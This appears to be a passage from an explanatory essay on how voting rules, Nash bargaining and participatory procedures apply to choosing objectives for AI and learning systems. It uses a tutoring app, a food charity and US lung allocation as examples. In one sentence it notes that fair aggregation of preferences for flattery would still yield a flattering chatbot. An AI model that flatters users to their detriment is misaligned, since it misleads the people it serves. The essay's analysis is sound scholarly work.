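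*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, takes a more favourable view of the standard method, which its subtitle calls "a decent utilitarian aligner". It analyses a version that clips the rewards, and concentrates on the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the model gives before training. The exponential result therefore looks more like a warning about where comparisons come from than an estimate of how badly ordinary training performs.

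*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that Copeland's rule comes close to the best distortion among deterministic rules, which don't use a lottery, when voters sometimes make mistakes. This holds for both this measure and another that treats utilities as distances.

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to. It approaches the best possible guarantee for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which means a loss of about 7% of the best achievable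 average instead of 22%.

These losses are much smaller than the theoretical worst cases, although coffee is an easy test. The method also requires developers to list the groups in advance and know who is in them. It works by giving different people different answers, which isn't possible when a single decision affects everyone. The tutoring company can recommend different lessons to different learners, but it can't both spread a week's lessons among all the teachers and give them to only a few.

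### When people answer strategically

So far, everyone has answered honestly, but under the Borda count they may do better by lying. With P, Q, R and S on the ballot, R wins with 6 points and Q is second with 5.5. Learners' honest ranking is Q, R, S, P. If they pretend to prefer S to R, R falls to 5 points, S rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and Q wins. The company also prefers Q to R and could get the same result with the same lie.

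Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who train a chatbot have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences, since the training amounts to a Borda count. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. If a rule involves no chance and at least three options can win, then either somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting or one person is a dictator.

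Under random dictatorship, the company would pick one party at random and adopt its first choice, so no party could gain by lying about its favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a method that removes the incentive to misreport. In the tutoring app, it would give P, Q and R a one-in-three chance each, the same as the maximal lottery. But it ignores second choices. If each party hated the others' favourites, and all three liked a fourth policy almost as much as their own favourite, random dictatorship would never choose the fourth.

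*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also mentions Median-of-MLEs, a learner that is approximately resistant to people who manipulate their comparisons. A median is harder to shift than an average because a wildly exaggerated report moves it no more than a slightly exaggerated one on the same side. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey further work on weighting reports so that people have reason to tell the truth.

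It is unclear how often this matters in practice. A paid rater who judges a few hundred pairs has little influence on the final model, doesn't know what the others will say and may not care about the result. An organised group is better placed to influence the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand the rule can do so through the comparisons they submit as well as the answers they give. The tutoring company has even more influence, since it decides which policies go on the ballot.

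### Should voting theory guide training?

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. Developers who pool comparisons are already using an aggregation rule. With social choice theory, they can identify that rule, predict where it will fail and find alternatives, many of them studied for decades. Halpern and colleagues make a similar case, and the links they describe between reward models and the Borda count are good evidence for it.

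*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs several loss functions (the quantities a model is trained to minimise) and proves that each corresponds to a different voting rule. A developer can then choose a voting rule and explain the choice, instead of getting the Borda count by default.

One objection is that training a chatbot isn't much like an election. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig point out that voters choose from a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can give an enormous range of related answers and changes while developers are still collecting data. Halpern and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a reward model has to generalise from a few raters, questions and answers to many that nobody has compared, and that a policy trained on a reward model with good properties may not share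 those properties. These differences limit which theorems apply, but developers still need a rule for combining preferences.

A voting rule also can't correct for people missing from the raters. In the Pell Grant example, a better rule might give more weight to the few low-income students among the raters, but if there were none, no rule could recover their preferences. Voting rules also count preferences whether or not they are well informed. If people enjoy flattery that leaves them worse off, counting their votes fairly will still produce a flattering chatbot.

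*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that technical design alone can't settle whose interests a system should serve. LaCroix treats this as a question of governance, which institutions have to keep managing as people contest earlier decisions. The tutoring app gives this view some support. Equal weights on the original scores favour Q, equal weights after rescaling favour R, and a knockout can favour P if the company sets the order. Parties who can predict these results will disagree about the rule for the same reasons they disagree about the policies.

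## Bargaining over the metric

Unlike the losing side in a vote, a party to a bargain can refuse the result. The tutoring company might outvote its teachers, but it can't make them give lessons. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any party can bring about the disagreement point alone. A party's fallback, meaning what it would get at the disagreement point, therefore limits what others can persuade it to accept.

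A veto protects each party, but it can leave everyone with their fallbacks. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes games in which a language model played the representatives of three groups. In one study with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group. In a later study with another model, two of the four possible plans benefited everyone, yet the groups agreed on one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. The voters approved every offer that benefited all three groups, so the missed agreements were due to the proposer's offers. Each game allowed only one offer, and people who could make counter-offers might do better.

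### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should agree on if they are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He looked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- The agreement is on the Pareto frontier (Pareto optimality).
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount (symmetry).
- Changing the units or the zero point of a party's scores doesn't change the agreement (scale invariance).
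- If the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it (contraction independence).

Exactly one rule meets all of them. It picks the agreement with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is a party's score under the agreement and d is its fallback. With more parties, the rule multiplies all their gains.

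To prove the result, we first rescale the scores so that both fallbacks are 0 and the agreement with the highest product gives each party 1. No available agreement can then have a total above 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1) could achieve a product above the maximum of 1. Next, we add imaginary agreements until the list is symmetrical, keeping every total at 2 or less. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the parties to choose (1, 1) from this longer list, and contraction independence then requires them to choose it from the original list too.

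In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Each man's units are arbitrary, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean he got the better deal.

### The tutoring app's bargain

At the disagreement point, learners, teachers and the company each score 2. Subtracting 2 from every score gives these gains:

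| Policy | Learners' gain | Teachers' gain | Company's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Q | 7 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |

R wins, and it would still win if the teachers' scores, including their fallback, were doubled, which would make the products 28, 56 and 96. The same doubling changed the winner under the equally weighted sum, but the Nash solution doesn't depend on comparing one party's gains with another's.

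Nash assumed that the parties could also agree on lotteries. In the app, a lottery with about a 26% chance of Q and a 74% chance of R would raise the product of average gains to about 50. The rest of the example assumes that the company must choose one policy for everyone.

Now suppose the company builds a library of recorded lessons and could run a reasonable service without its teachers. The other parties' fallbacks stay at 2.

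| Company's fallback | Product for P | Product for Q | Product for R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 28 | 48 | R |
| 4.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 8 | Q |
| 5.5 | 7 | 3.5 | Company refuses | P |

R gives the company 5, so it is barely worth accepting over a fallback of 4.5 and not worth accepting over one of 5.5. With the better library, the learners' score falls from 6 to 3 and the teachers' from 6 to 4, although none of the policies has changed and the company may never use the recordings. The bargain reflects how well each party could manage without the others. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* points out that parties have a reason to improve their fallbacks before they negotiate, so a company might build such a library mainly as a threat.

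Attitudes to risk also affect the Nash solution. Kıbrıs describes the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the country will charge on EU goods. The country wants a high tariff and the EU a low one. If neither is averse to risk, the solution is halfway between 0 and the maximum. If the country is more risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to a third of the maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a risk-averse party gets more utility from its first small gains, so the product of the two parties' utilities is highest when that party receives a smaller share. A teacher who can't afford to lose her income may get a smaller share for the same reason.

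Patience can also give a party bargaining power. In a well-known model, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts, and the more patient party gets more. As both become very patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. A company with savings can wait through a term without lessons more easily than a teacher with rent to pay.

### When the parties expect different things

So far, the parties have agreed about what each policy would do. When they disagree about this, they can bargain over what the system should do depending on whose prediction turns out to be right. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

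They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this to half a cake, which is worth 20. But a robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't follow this plan. If both weights are above a third, it always cuts the cake in half. If one weight is below a third, it gives the whole cake to the other person whatever the colour.

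Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy, judged by what each party expects at the start, has to do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It must also shift weight towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the system observes:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what happened

The new weights are then scaled to add up to 1. For example, if two parties have equal weights and gave an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2 once it happens. If a second event with the same probabilities happens, they become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the parties always agree on the probabilities, the weights never change, which gives the fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out that the result extends to more than two parties.

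Suppose the tutoring app's teachers and the company negotiate over P and R. For simplicity, learners don't take part. The two parties plan a trial in which the app spreads lessons among more teachers. The teachers think there is an 80% chance that most learners will stay, while the company thinks the chance is 20%. Assume that the result doesn't change how either party scores the policies.

With equal weights, P scores 6.5 and R scores 5.5, so a fixed reward with those weights would choose P regardless of the trial's result. Under this plan, if most learners stay, the teachers' weight rises to 0.8 and R wins by 5.8 to 5. If they leave, the company's weight rises to 0.8 and P wins. Teachers think there is a 0.8 chance that most learners will stay, so they expect an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 for themselves. The company thinks there is a 0.8 chance that they will leave, so it expects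 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. Both prefer the plan to a coin toss between P and R, which would average 5 for the teachers and 7 for the company.

The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one of them may know something that the other would want to hear first. For instance, the company may have data from an earlier trial. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for such information, but leaves the procedure for future work.

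### Should they be allowed to bet?

Some economists doubt that a bet is an improvement just because both parties agree to it. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) accepts trades based on different tastes, since tastes cannot be wrong. But when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore proposes counting a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is a single belief that, if they all held it, would justify the change for each of them.

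The plan for the tutoring trial fails this test when compared with the coin toss. Teachers should prefer the plan only if the chance that most learners stay is above 50%, and the company only if it is below 50%, so no shared estimate could justify the plan for both. The cake plan also fails, because the two parties would get a total of 30 from betting and 40 from sharing, so they can't both gain from betting if they agree on the odds.

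Even agreement about an event's probability can be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses cases in which people give an event the same probability only because each has different private information, so their estimate might change if they pooled what they knew.

The parties could reply that they understand the bet and are entitled to make it. That reply is more convincing when they risk only their own interests. If the teachers and the company bet on which policy learners get, the learners bear some of the consequences without having agreed to the risk.

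### When the losing party wants to renegotiate

A party that was happy with the bet may regret it after losing. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) simulated this on a small grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it had a 20% chance of slipping on each move.

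When every move succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given eight successes in a row a probability of only about 17%. It thought the system had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the turn, when its expected reward dropped sharply. In a version where moves could slip, the first slip permanently reduced the first party's weight to zero, because that party had considered a slip impossible.

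Desai and colleagues warn that parties who expect little further reward may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could lead to more successful negotiations if the parties still uphold them once the bets are settled. They leave cases in which the parties keep some control over the system for future work, although this is usually the case in practice.

Whether the loser leaves depends on its fallback. If the company loses the bet on the trial, it gets 5 from R. It would complain but stay if its fallback were 2, but it would do better to leave if its fallback were 5.5. In that case the teachers might have to offer it P after all, and if they expected this, they would have little reason to accept the bet.

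The contract could limit how far the weights can move, for example by keeping each party's weight at 0.4 or above. The company would then have less to regret, but P would still beat R by 6 to 5.6 after a successful trial, so the teachers would gain nothing from having been right. The parties could instead agree to renegotiate every year, as businesses with incomplete contracts often do. But their fallbacks can change in the meantime. If the company records the teachers' lessons during the first year, the teachers may be easier to replace by the second.

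### Who is missing, and who starts ahead

The Nash solution protects only people who can refuse. Nash considered the case in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, but many learning systems affect people without their consent. The residents of Los Gatos, for example, couldn't stop the routing apps by refusing to use them. A bargain between drivers and the app companies could benefit both groups while making the residents' streets worse.

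A representative could bargain on the residents' behalf, but someone would have to choose the representative and decide what would happen if the representative refused. The number of seats also matters. If two teachers' unions with the same scores joined the tutoring company's negotiations, the teachers' gain would count twice in the product. With the company's fallback at 4.5, the products would be 18 for P, 10.5 for Q and 32 for R, so R would win instead of Q. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of the Nash rule that uses each party's bargaining power as the exponent on its gain. These exponents could offset the extra seat, but someone would first have to decide how much influence the teachers should have.

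The most serious objection is that a bargain preserves unfair starting points. Kıbrıs notes that the rules give the same result for any two negotiations with the same available scores and disagreement point. Teachers with a poor fallback therefore get the same result whether they turned down other jobs or the company persuaded other employers not to hire them.

Different rules reduce this problem to different degrees. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of Nash's conditions, contraction independence, with the requirement that a party not lose when its opportunities grow and the other's best possible score stays the same. For two parties, only one rule meets the revised conditions. It compares each party's gain with the largest gain that party could get from any agreement everyone would accept. The egalitarian rule compares the gains directly.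 The table applies both rules to the app, along with two that ignore fallbacks.

| What the rule maximises | Company's fallback 2 | Company's fallback 4.5 | Company's fallback 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gains (Nash) | R | Q | P |
| Smallest gain, as a share of the party's largest possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | R | Q | P and Q tie |
| Smallest gain (egalitarian) | R | P and Q tie | P |
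| Sum of scores | Q | Q | Q |
| Lowest score | R | R | R, but the company refuses |

Maximising the lowest score protects the worst-off party and always favours R in this example. Like the sum of scores, it requires a common scale. But a company with a fallback of 5.5 would reject R. If nobody can compel it to accept, learners and teachers get 2 each, which is less than either would get under P.

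The best defense of bargaining is that a rule ignoring power may produce a fair plan that the powerful party never carries out. Critch has a similar concern about countries that might share an advanced AI system. If they can't agree on whose interests it should serve, they may build competing systems and race each other, leaving less time to make them safe.

Stakeholders can accept that fallbacks matter without accepting the present ones. Suppose a rival app opens and raises the learners' fallback to 3.5, while the company's is 5.5. Learners now refuse P, the company still refuses R, and the parties settle on Q, which raises the learners' score from 3 to 9. Better fallbacks don't always help, though. If the teachers' fallback also rose to 3.5, they would refuse Q, leaving no policy that everyone would accept.

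### Bargaining formulas in training

Developers have also applied bargaining formulas to training. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) traces one approach to Navon and colleagues, who in 2022 treated the tasks a model learns together as parties to a bargain. The paper uses the same idea to merge experts, the specialised parts of some large models. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) draws on Nash bargaining to divide credit for a reward among parts of an answer.

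*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* describes how to add Navon and colleagues' method to reinforcement learning for a language model with several rewards. At each step, the program computes the change to the model that would improve each reward. It then combines these changes, weighting each reward by roughly one divided by the improvement it gets from the combined change. A reward that would otherwise improve very little therefore gets more weight. The method is scale-invariant, so multiplying one reward by 100 would not make it dominate, apart from any effect of the program's limits on the weights.

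Other methods apply bargaining to the preferences of different groups of people. Cai and colleagues report that methods based on bargaining or social welfare can improve fairness and stop one group from dominating, but that the results depend strongly on the formula developers choose.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) concerns systems that propose how to divide something among several parties. It argues that a model trained on human negotiations will copy people's mistakes, such as settling too early or giving too much weight to the first offer, and reproduce differences in their power. Its method therefore guides the model towards the Nash solution. This may correct for a party that negotiates badly, but not for one that entered the talks with a poor fallback.

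Rewards or parts of a network can't refuse an agreement, so a "bargain" between them is a formula for setting weights. The same would be true if the tutoring company trained its app to maximise the product of gains without asking learners or teachers. The company would supply both the scores and the fallbacks, and could move the result from R to Q just by reporting that it could get 4.5 on its own.

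## Who sets the measure: joint procedures, individual choice and law

The tutoring company could influence the result of its own bargaining formula because it supplied all the numbers. Learners and teachers could supply some of them through a joint procedure, such as a vote or a panel. The company could also let each learner choose the metric for her own lessons, or a legislature could restrict what the company may do.

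Critics say that joint procedures often legitimize a decision without transferring any power. A company can invite teachers to a workshop, release policy P as planned and then say that it consulted them. One test is whether the participants could have obtained a result that the operator didn't want. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* argues that public involvement needs a clear target: a specific model, standard, regulation or deployment that the public's input could change. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, which describes pilot projects with the social platform Discord and the City of Amsterdam, adds that people should join early enough to influence decisions and be able to see what difference they made.

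### Finding a person's metric from comparisons

Participants may not know their own weights. Few teachers could say how many needless extra lessons are as bad as the app overlooking one struggling learner. Metric elicitation infers these weights from a person's choices between pairs of systems. Koyejo explains in *Model-Based Preference Optimization* how it works for systems that sort cases into two classes.

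Suppose the app flags learners who need extra help, and the company has four versions of it. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Struggling learners missed | Learners flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 140 |
| 3 | 15 | 175 |
| 4 | 10 | 240 |

Version 1 makes the fewest errors in total, so a company that looked only at accuracy would choose it. A teacher who prefers version 2 accepts 80 more needless flags to find 20 more struggling learners, so she considers missing one learner at least as bad as 4 needless flags. If she also prefers version 2 to version 4, which finds 10 more learners but adds 100 needless flags, she considers missing one learner no worse than 10 needless flags. Versions 2 and 3 differ by 35 needless flags and 5 learners, so her choice between them shows whether she considers missing one learner better or worse than 7 needless flags.

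In the basic method, the person's metric is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. The best system for any set of weights lies on the boundary of what is achievable, and a program can search along that boundary for the point the person prefers. If each round of questions halves the range of possible weights, ten rounds shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size.

The method assumes that the person has a steady exchange rate between the two kinds of error. The parent who couldn't compare privacy with openness would still have to pick something, and the program would turn her picks into a weight. The basic version also assumes that people answer without mistakes, though Koyejo notes that later versions tolerate some mistakes. Other versions deal with groups of stakeholders, which brings back the problem of choosing an aggregation rule. The company also decides, before anyone answers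 a question, that only these two kinds of error count.

### A food charity's stakeholders write its rule

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers sometimes had to place more than 100 donations each in a day and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers would have to drive further.

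In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to write a rule for this trade-off. Of the 23 participants who started, 15 completed every stage. The researchers drew eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation. Each participant was shown 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair, and a program learned weights from the answers. Each participant then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Finally, they saw where their two models disagreed and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five the handwritten one.

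One man chose his handwritten rule over the learned model, although the rule predicted 76% of his answers to new comparisons and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. His view poses a difficulty for metric elicitation, which treats a person's choices as the evidence of what they value. Another participant, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter, so the procedure helped form her view as well as record it.

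When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and the program combines the rankings with a Borda count. All but one participant thought voting power should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. If there were only two possible recipients and each group voted as a bloc, staff would lose only if all three other groups opposed them.

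In a test on records of past donations, the rule distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it fair, and building it revealed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. These results are encouraging, but a test on past records can't show whether volunteers would accept the longer drives, and the people who judged the rule fair had also volunteered to help write it.

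The charity kept a good deal of control. The program shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them, but the dispatcher makes the final choice. A dispatcher who always picked the nearest of the twelve could bring back part of the old pattern. But the participants themselves gave staff the most votes, because staff knew the whole operation, and nearly all of them, including the donors, gave donors the fewest votes or as few as any other group. Before the project, the outside groups had no vote.

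The people who eat the food still have no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from, and that the charity didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The borrowers in the car-finance study also had no direct say, though both groups perhaps had the most at stake.

Participants in the charity's project could weigh poverty against distance, but they could not ask for more drivers. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* makes a broader objection, arguing from the example of school assignment algorithms that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. A family ranking five bad schools can say which it dislikes least, but it can't use the ranking to ask for a good one.

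Some operators give participants the final say. Every year, a foundation in the Swiss city of Winterthur invites about forty residents, chosen by lot, to distribute roughly 400,000 Swiss francs among cultural projects. According to *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), the residents review applications, deliberate in groups and make the final funding decisions. The foundation set up the scheme and provides the money, but the residents can fund projects it dislikes. A panel that chose a metric for a learning system would have a harder job, because the metric would keep shaping the system's behaviour after the panel disbanded.

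### A survey about job matching

Surveys can reach many more people than workshops. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 people in the United States to compare pairs of imaginary models for a job-matching website. Each question listed ten applicants with their race, their expertise, whether an employer had hired them and what each model had predicted. The researchers used each person's answers to twenty such questions to estimate how much that person valued each of seven metrics.

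| Metric | What it measures in the study |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were correct |
| Specificity | Among applicants who weren't hired, the share the model got right |
| Sensitivity | Among applicants who were hired, the share the model got right |
| Precision | Among applicants the model expected to be hired, the share who were |
| Disparate impact | Black applicants' rate of favourable predictions divided by White applicants' rate |
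| Equality of opportunity | Sensitivity for Black applicants divided by sensitivity for White applicants |
| Counterfactual fairness | Share of all applicants who had high expertise and a favourable prediction |

The researchers sorted the participants into five clusters. The two largest contained 89% of the participants, who showed no preference for or against the three fairness metrics. One of these clusters favoured specificity and the other precision. The remaining 92 people had stronger views on fairness but disagreed. A cluster of 41 favoured equality of opportunity and gave disparate impact a low priority, while a cluster of 22 did the reverse. The other 29 gave a low priority to both equality of opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

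If a company averaged everyone's weights, fairness would therefore count for very little. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could marginalise minorities, and they suggest recruiting a diverse group of evaluators and telling people who don't prioritise fairness why it is important. Explanation is reasonable if people have misunderstood a metric, but an operator that keeps explaining until people give the answer it wants is not letting them decide.

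The percentages are weak evidence about the public. Of the participants, 62% were aged 25 to 34, 89% were White, nearly 95% had experience of developing a machine learning model, and all had jobs. Twenty choices are also few for estimating seven weights, especially since several of the metrics tend to rise together. The four performance metrics treat employers' past hiring decisions as correct, so someone who thought those decisions were prejudiced could express that only through the fairness metrics.

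No company had promised to use the answers, so the survey shows what a consultation might find but not what would happen afterwards. A consultation in American medicine went further because its organisers had to write an actual rule.

### The public weights for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. The committee that designed its lung allocation score had to choose weights for competing goals, much as the tutoring company does. Unlike a learning system, the score doesn't learn from results; its weights change only when people change them.

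Before March 2023, the network sorted lung patients into categories that depended heavily on distance from the donor. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, point out that a patient 249 nautical miles away could rank ahead of a much sicker one 251 nautical miles away. The committee wanted to replace the categories with a single score from 0 to 100 for each patient.

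In 2020 it invited the public to compare the goals in pairs and rate how much more important one was than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part and spent an average of eight minutes on it. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives. The table gives each of six groups equal weight and compares their answers with the old system and with the score the committee proposed in 2021.

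| Goal | Old system (estimated) | Public exercise | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Biology that makes a patient hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Priority for people who have donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% |
| Short distance and efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 10% |

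The 81% is an extreme estimate because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one more than 4,400 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, proximity counted for far less, though still more than any other factor. But the public clearly wanted distance to matter less than it did, and the new score reflects that preference.

The groups disagreed about other goals. Professionals from the organisations that recover donated organs ranked priority for past donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The old formula for medical priority gave urgency twice as much weight as survival. Members of the general public wanted nearly the opposite, with weights of 36% for urgency and 64% for survival, whereas hospital professionals preferred 56% and 44%.

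The committee then simulated the effects of different weights. It tested four sets at first, including two close to the public's answers, and then six more. Under the weights it finally chose, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival, with the other goals unchanged, would have cut deaths further, to 231, but 23.71% of transplant recipients would have died within two years, compared with 23.44% under the chosen weights. By weighting urgency and survival equally, the committee accepted more deaths on the waiting list in exchange for slightly better survival after transplants.

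The 196 participants in the exercise didn't make this decision. Alcorn reminded the committee, whose members were about to repeat the exercise themselves, that it was not an opinion poll. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) says the results "can help inform" the weights. Federal rules also limited the options, for example by restricting the use of a patient's place of residence.

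Public input still seems to have influenced the period over which survival was measured. Some participants objected that one year was too short, and the committee switched to five, partly because an analysis had shown that five-year predictions were about as reliable. It would be hard to argue that the answers should have bound the committee, since the participants had selected themselves, most had spent only a few minutes on the task, and they hadn't seen how many deaths each set of weights might lead to. The exercise doesn't prove that the public chose the weights, because the committee gave past donors less than half the weight that the public did.

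#### A revision after seven months

The score took effect on 9 March 2023. In July, OPTN acknowledged that fewer patients with type O blood were getting transplants than expected. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* attributes this to the simulations, which had not screened out donors with incompatible blood types. Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, so a simulation without this check understates how hard it is to find lungs for them.

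*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the network proposed new points and gave the public two weeks to comment, from 24 August to 7 September. The committee left the proposal unchanged after the comment period. From 27 September, patients received 5 points for type O blood, 2.2382 for type B, 0.3032 for type A and none for type AB (UNOS, *Implementation notice*, 2023). The maximum for blood type was still 5, so the revision changed the scale within that goal but kept the balance between goals. Transplants for type O patients then rose.

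The size of the harm is in dispute. Medical Xpress (2024) reported the network's estimate that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months. A team at the University of Colorado calculated that the error had probably deprived them of 138 transplants.

A bigger or better consultation would probably not have prevented the error, because the participants were comparing goals and the mistake was in the simulation. Monitoring the results by blood type revealed the mistake. The two-week consultation on the correction had no visible effect on the text, but a longer one would have kept type O patients waiting under the faulty rule for longer.

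A learning system would be harder to monitor in this way. If the lung score had retrained itself every night, its designers would have had to work out whether the shortfall came from the weights, the data or something the system had learned since March.

### Keeping a record of the choice

Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep a running document called a Reward Report. Designers use it to record the system's measures, the feasible alternatives and why they rejected them, what they expect the system to do, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions.

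Developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model and its performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would not be enough to hold designers to account, because the cards don't explain why designers chose an objective or how the system changes through use. Impact assessments usually take place before an organisation buys or builds a system, so they also miss what happens later. The researchers wrote example Reward Reports for several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

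In its report, the tutoring company might write that it chose R over Q in September to spread work among teachers. It might add that it expects learners to wait no more than two days for a lesson and will reconsider if they wait longer. If the average wait reached four days in January, a learner could quote that condition to the company. Without the report, the company could claim that it had always expected long waits. At CarCorp, a similar record would have shown when a credit score above 500 replaced the plan to match borrowers with dealers.

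A Reward Report doesn't give the learner a right to a different policy. The company writes it, decides how candid to be and may keep it private. The report makes a broken promise easier to prove, which is most useful to people who already have some power over the company, such as regulators, large customers or a well-organised group of teachers.

### Letting each user choose

For some decisions, people don't need to agree. If one person wants a feed full of football and her brother wants foreign news, the platform can give each of them what they want without a vote. Individual choice also avoids having to compare one person's gains with another's. It partly answers the charge of paternalism, since nobody has to decide for the user what is good for her. It also transfers power from the company to the user, because her choice takes effect whether or not the company likes it.

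The tutoring app could let a learner choose between preparing for an exam and exploring a subject out of curiosity, or decide how strictly the chatbot marks her work. This would not be very hard technically, since Shen and colleagues' method already lets users change the weights on different objectives without retraining the model.

But few people change their settings. In their synthesis of research on values in recommender systems, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list designing controls that people will actually use among the field's open problems. If 5% of users change a setting, whoever chose the default has set the metric for the other 95%. Some of those users will be content with the default, but others won't know they have a choice or won't get round to making it, and the company can't easily tell the two groups apart.

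Companies can also discourage people from choosing. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that the European Union has required large platforms to offer an alternative to their usual ranking since 2023. Analysts cited in the article say platforms got around this, for example by making the option hard to find. A software engineering professor told the newspaper that social media encourages "inertia" and that people are used to accepting default settings.

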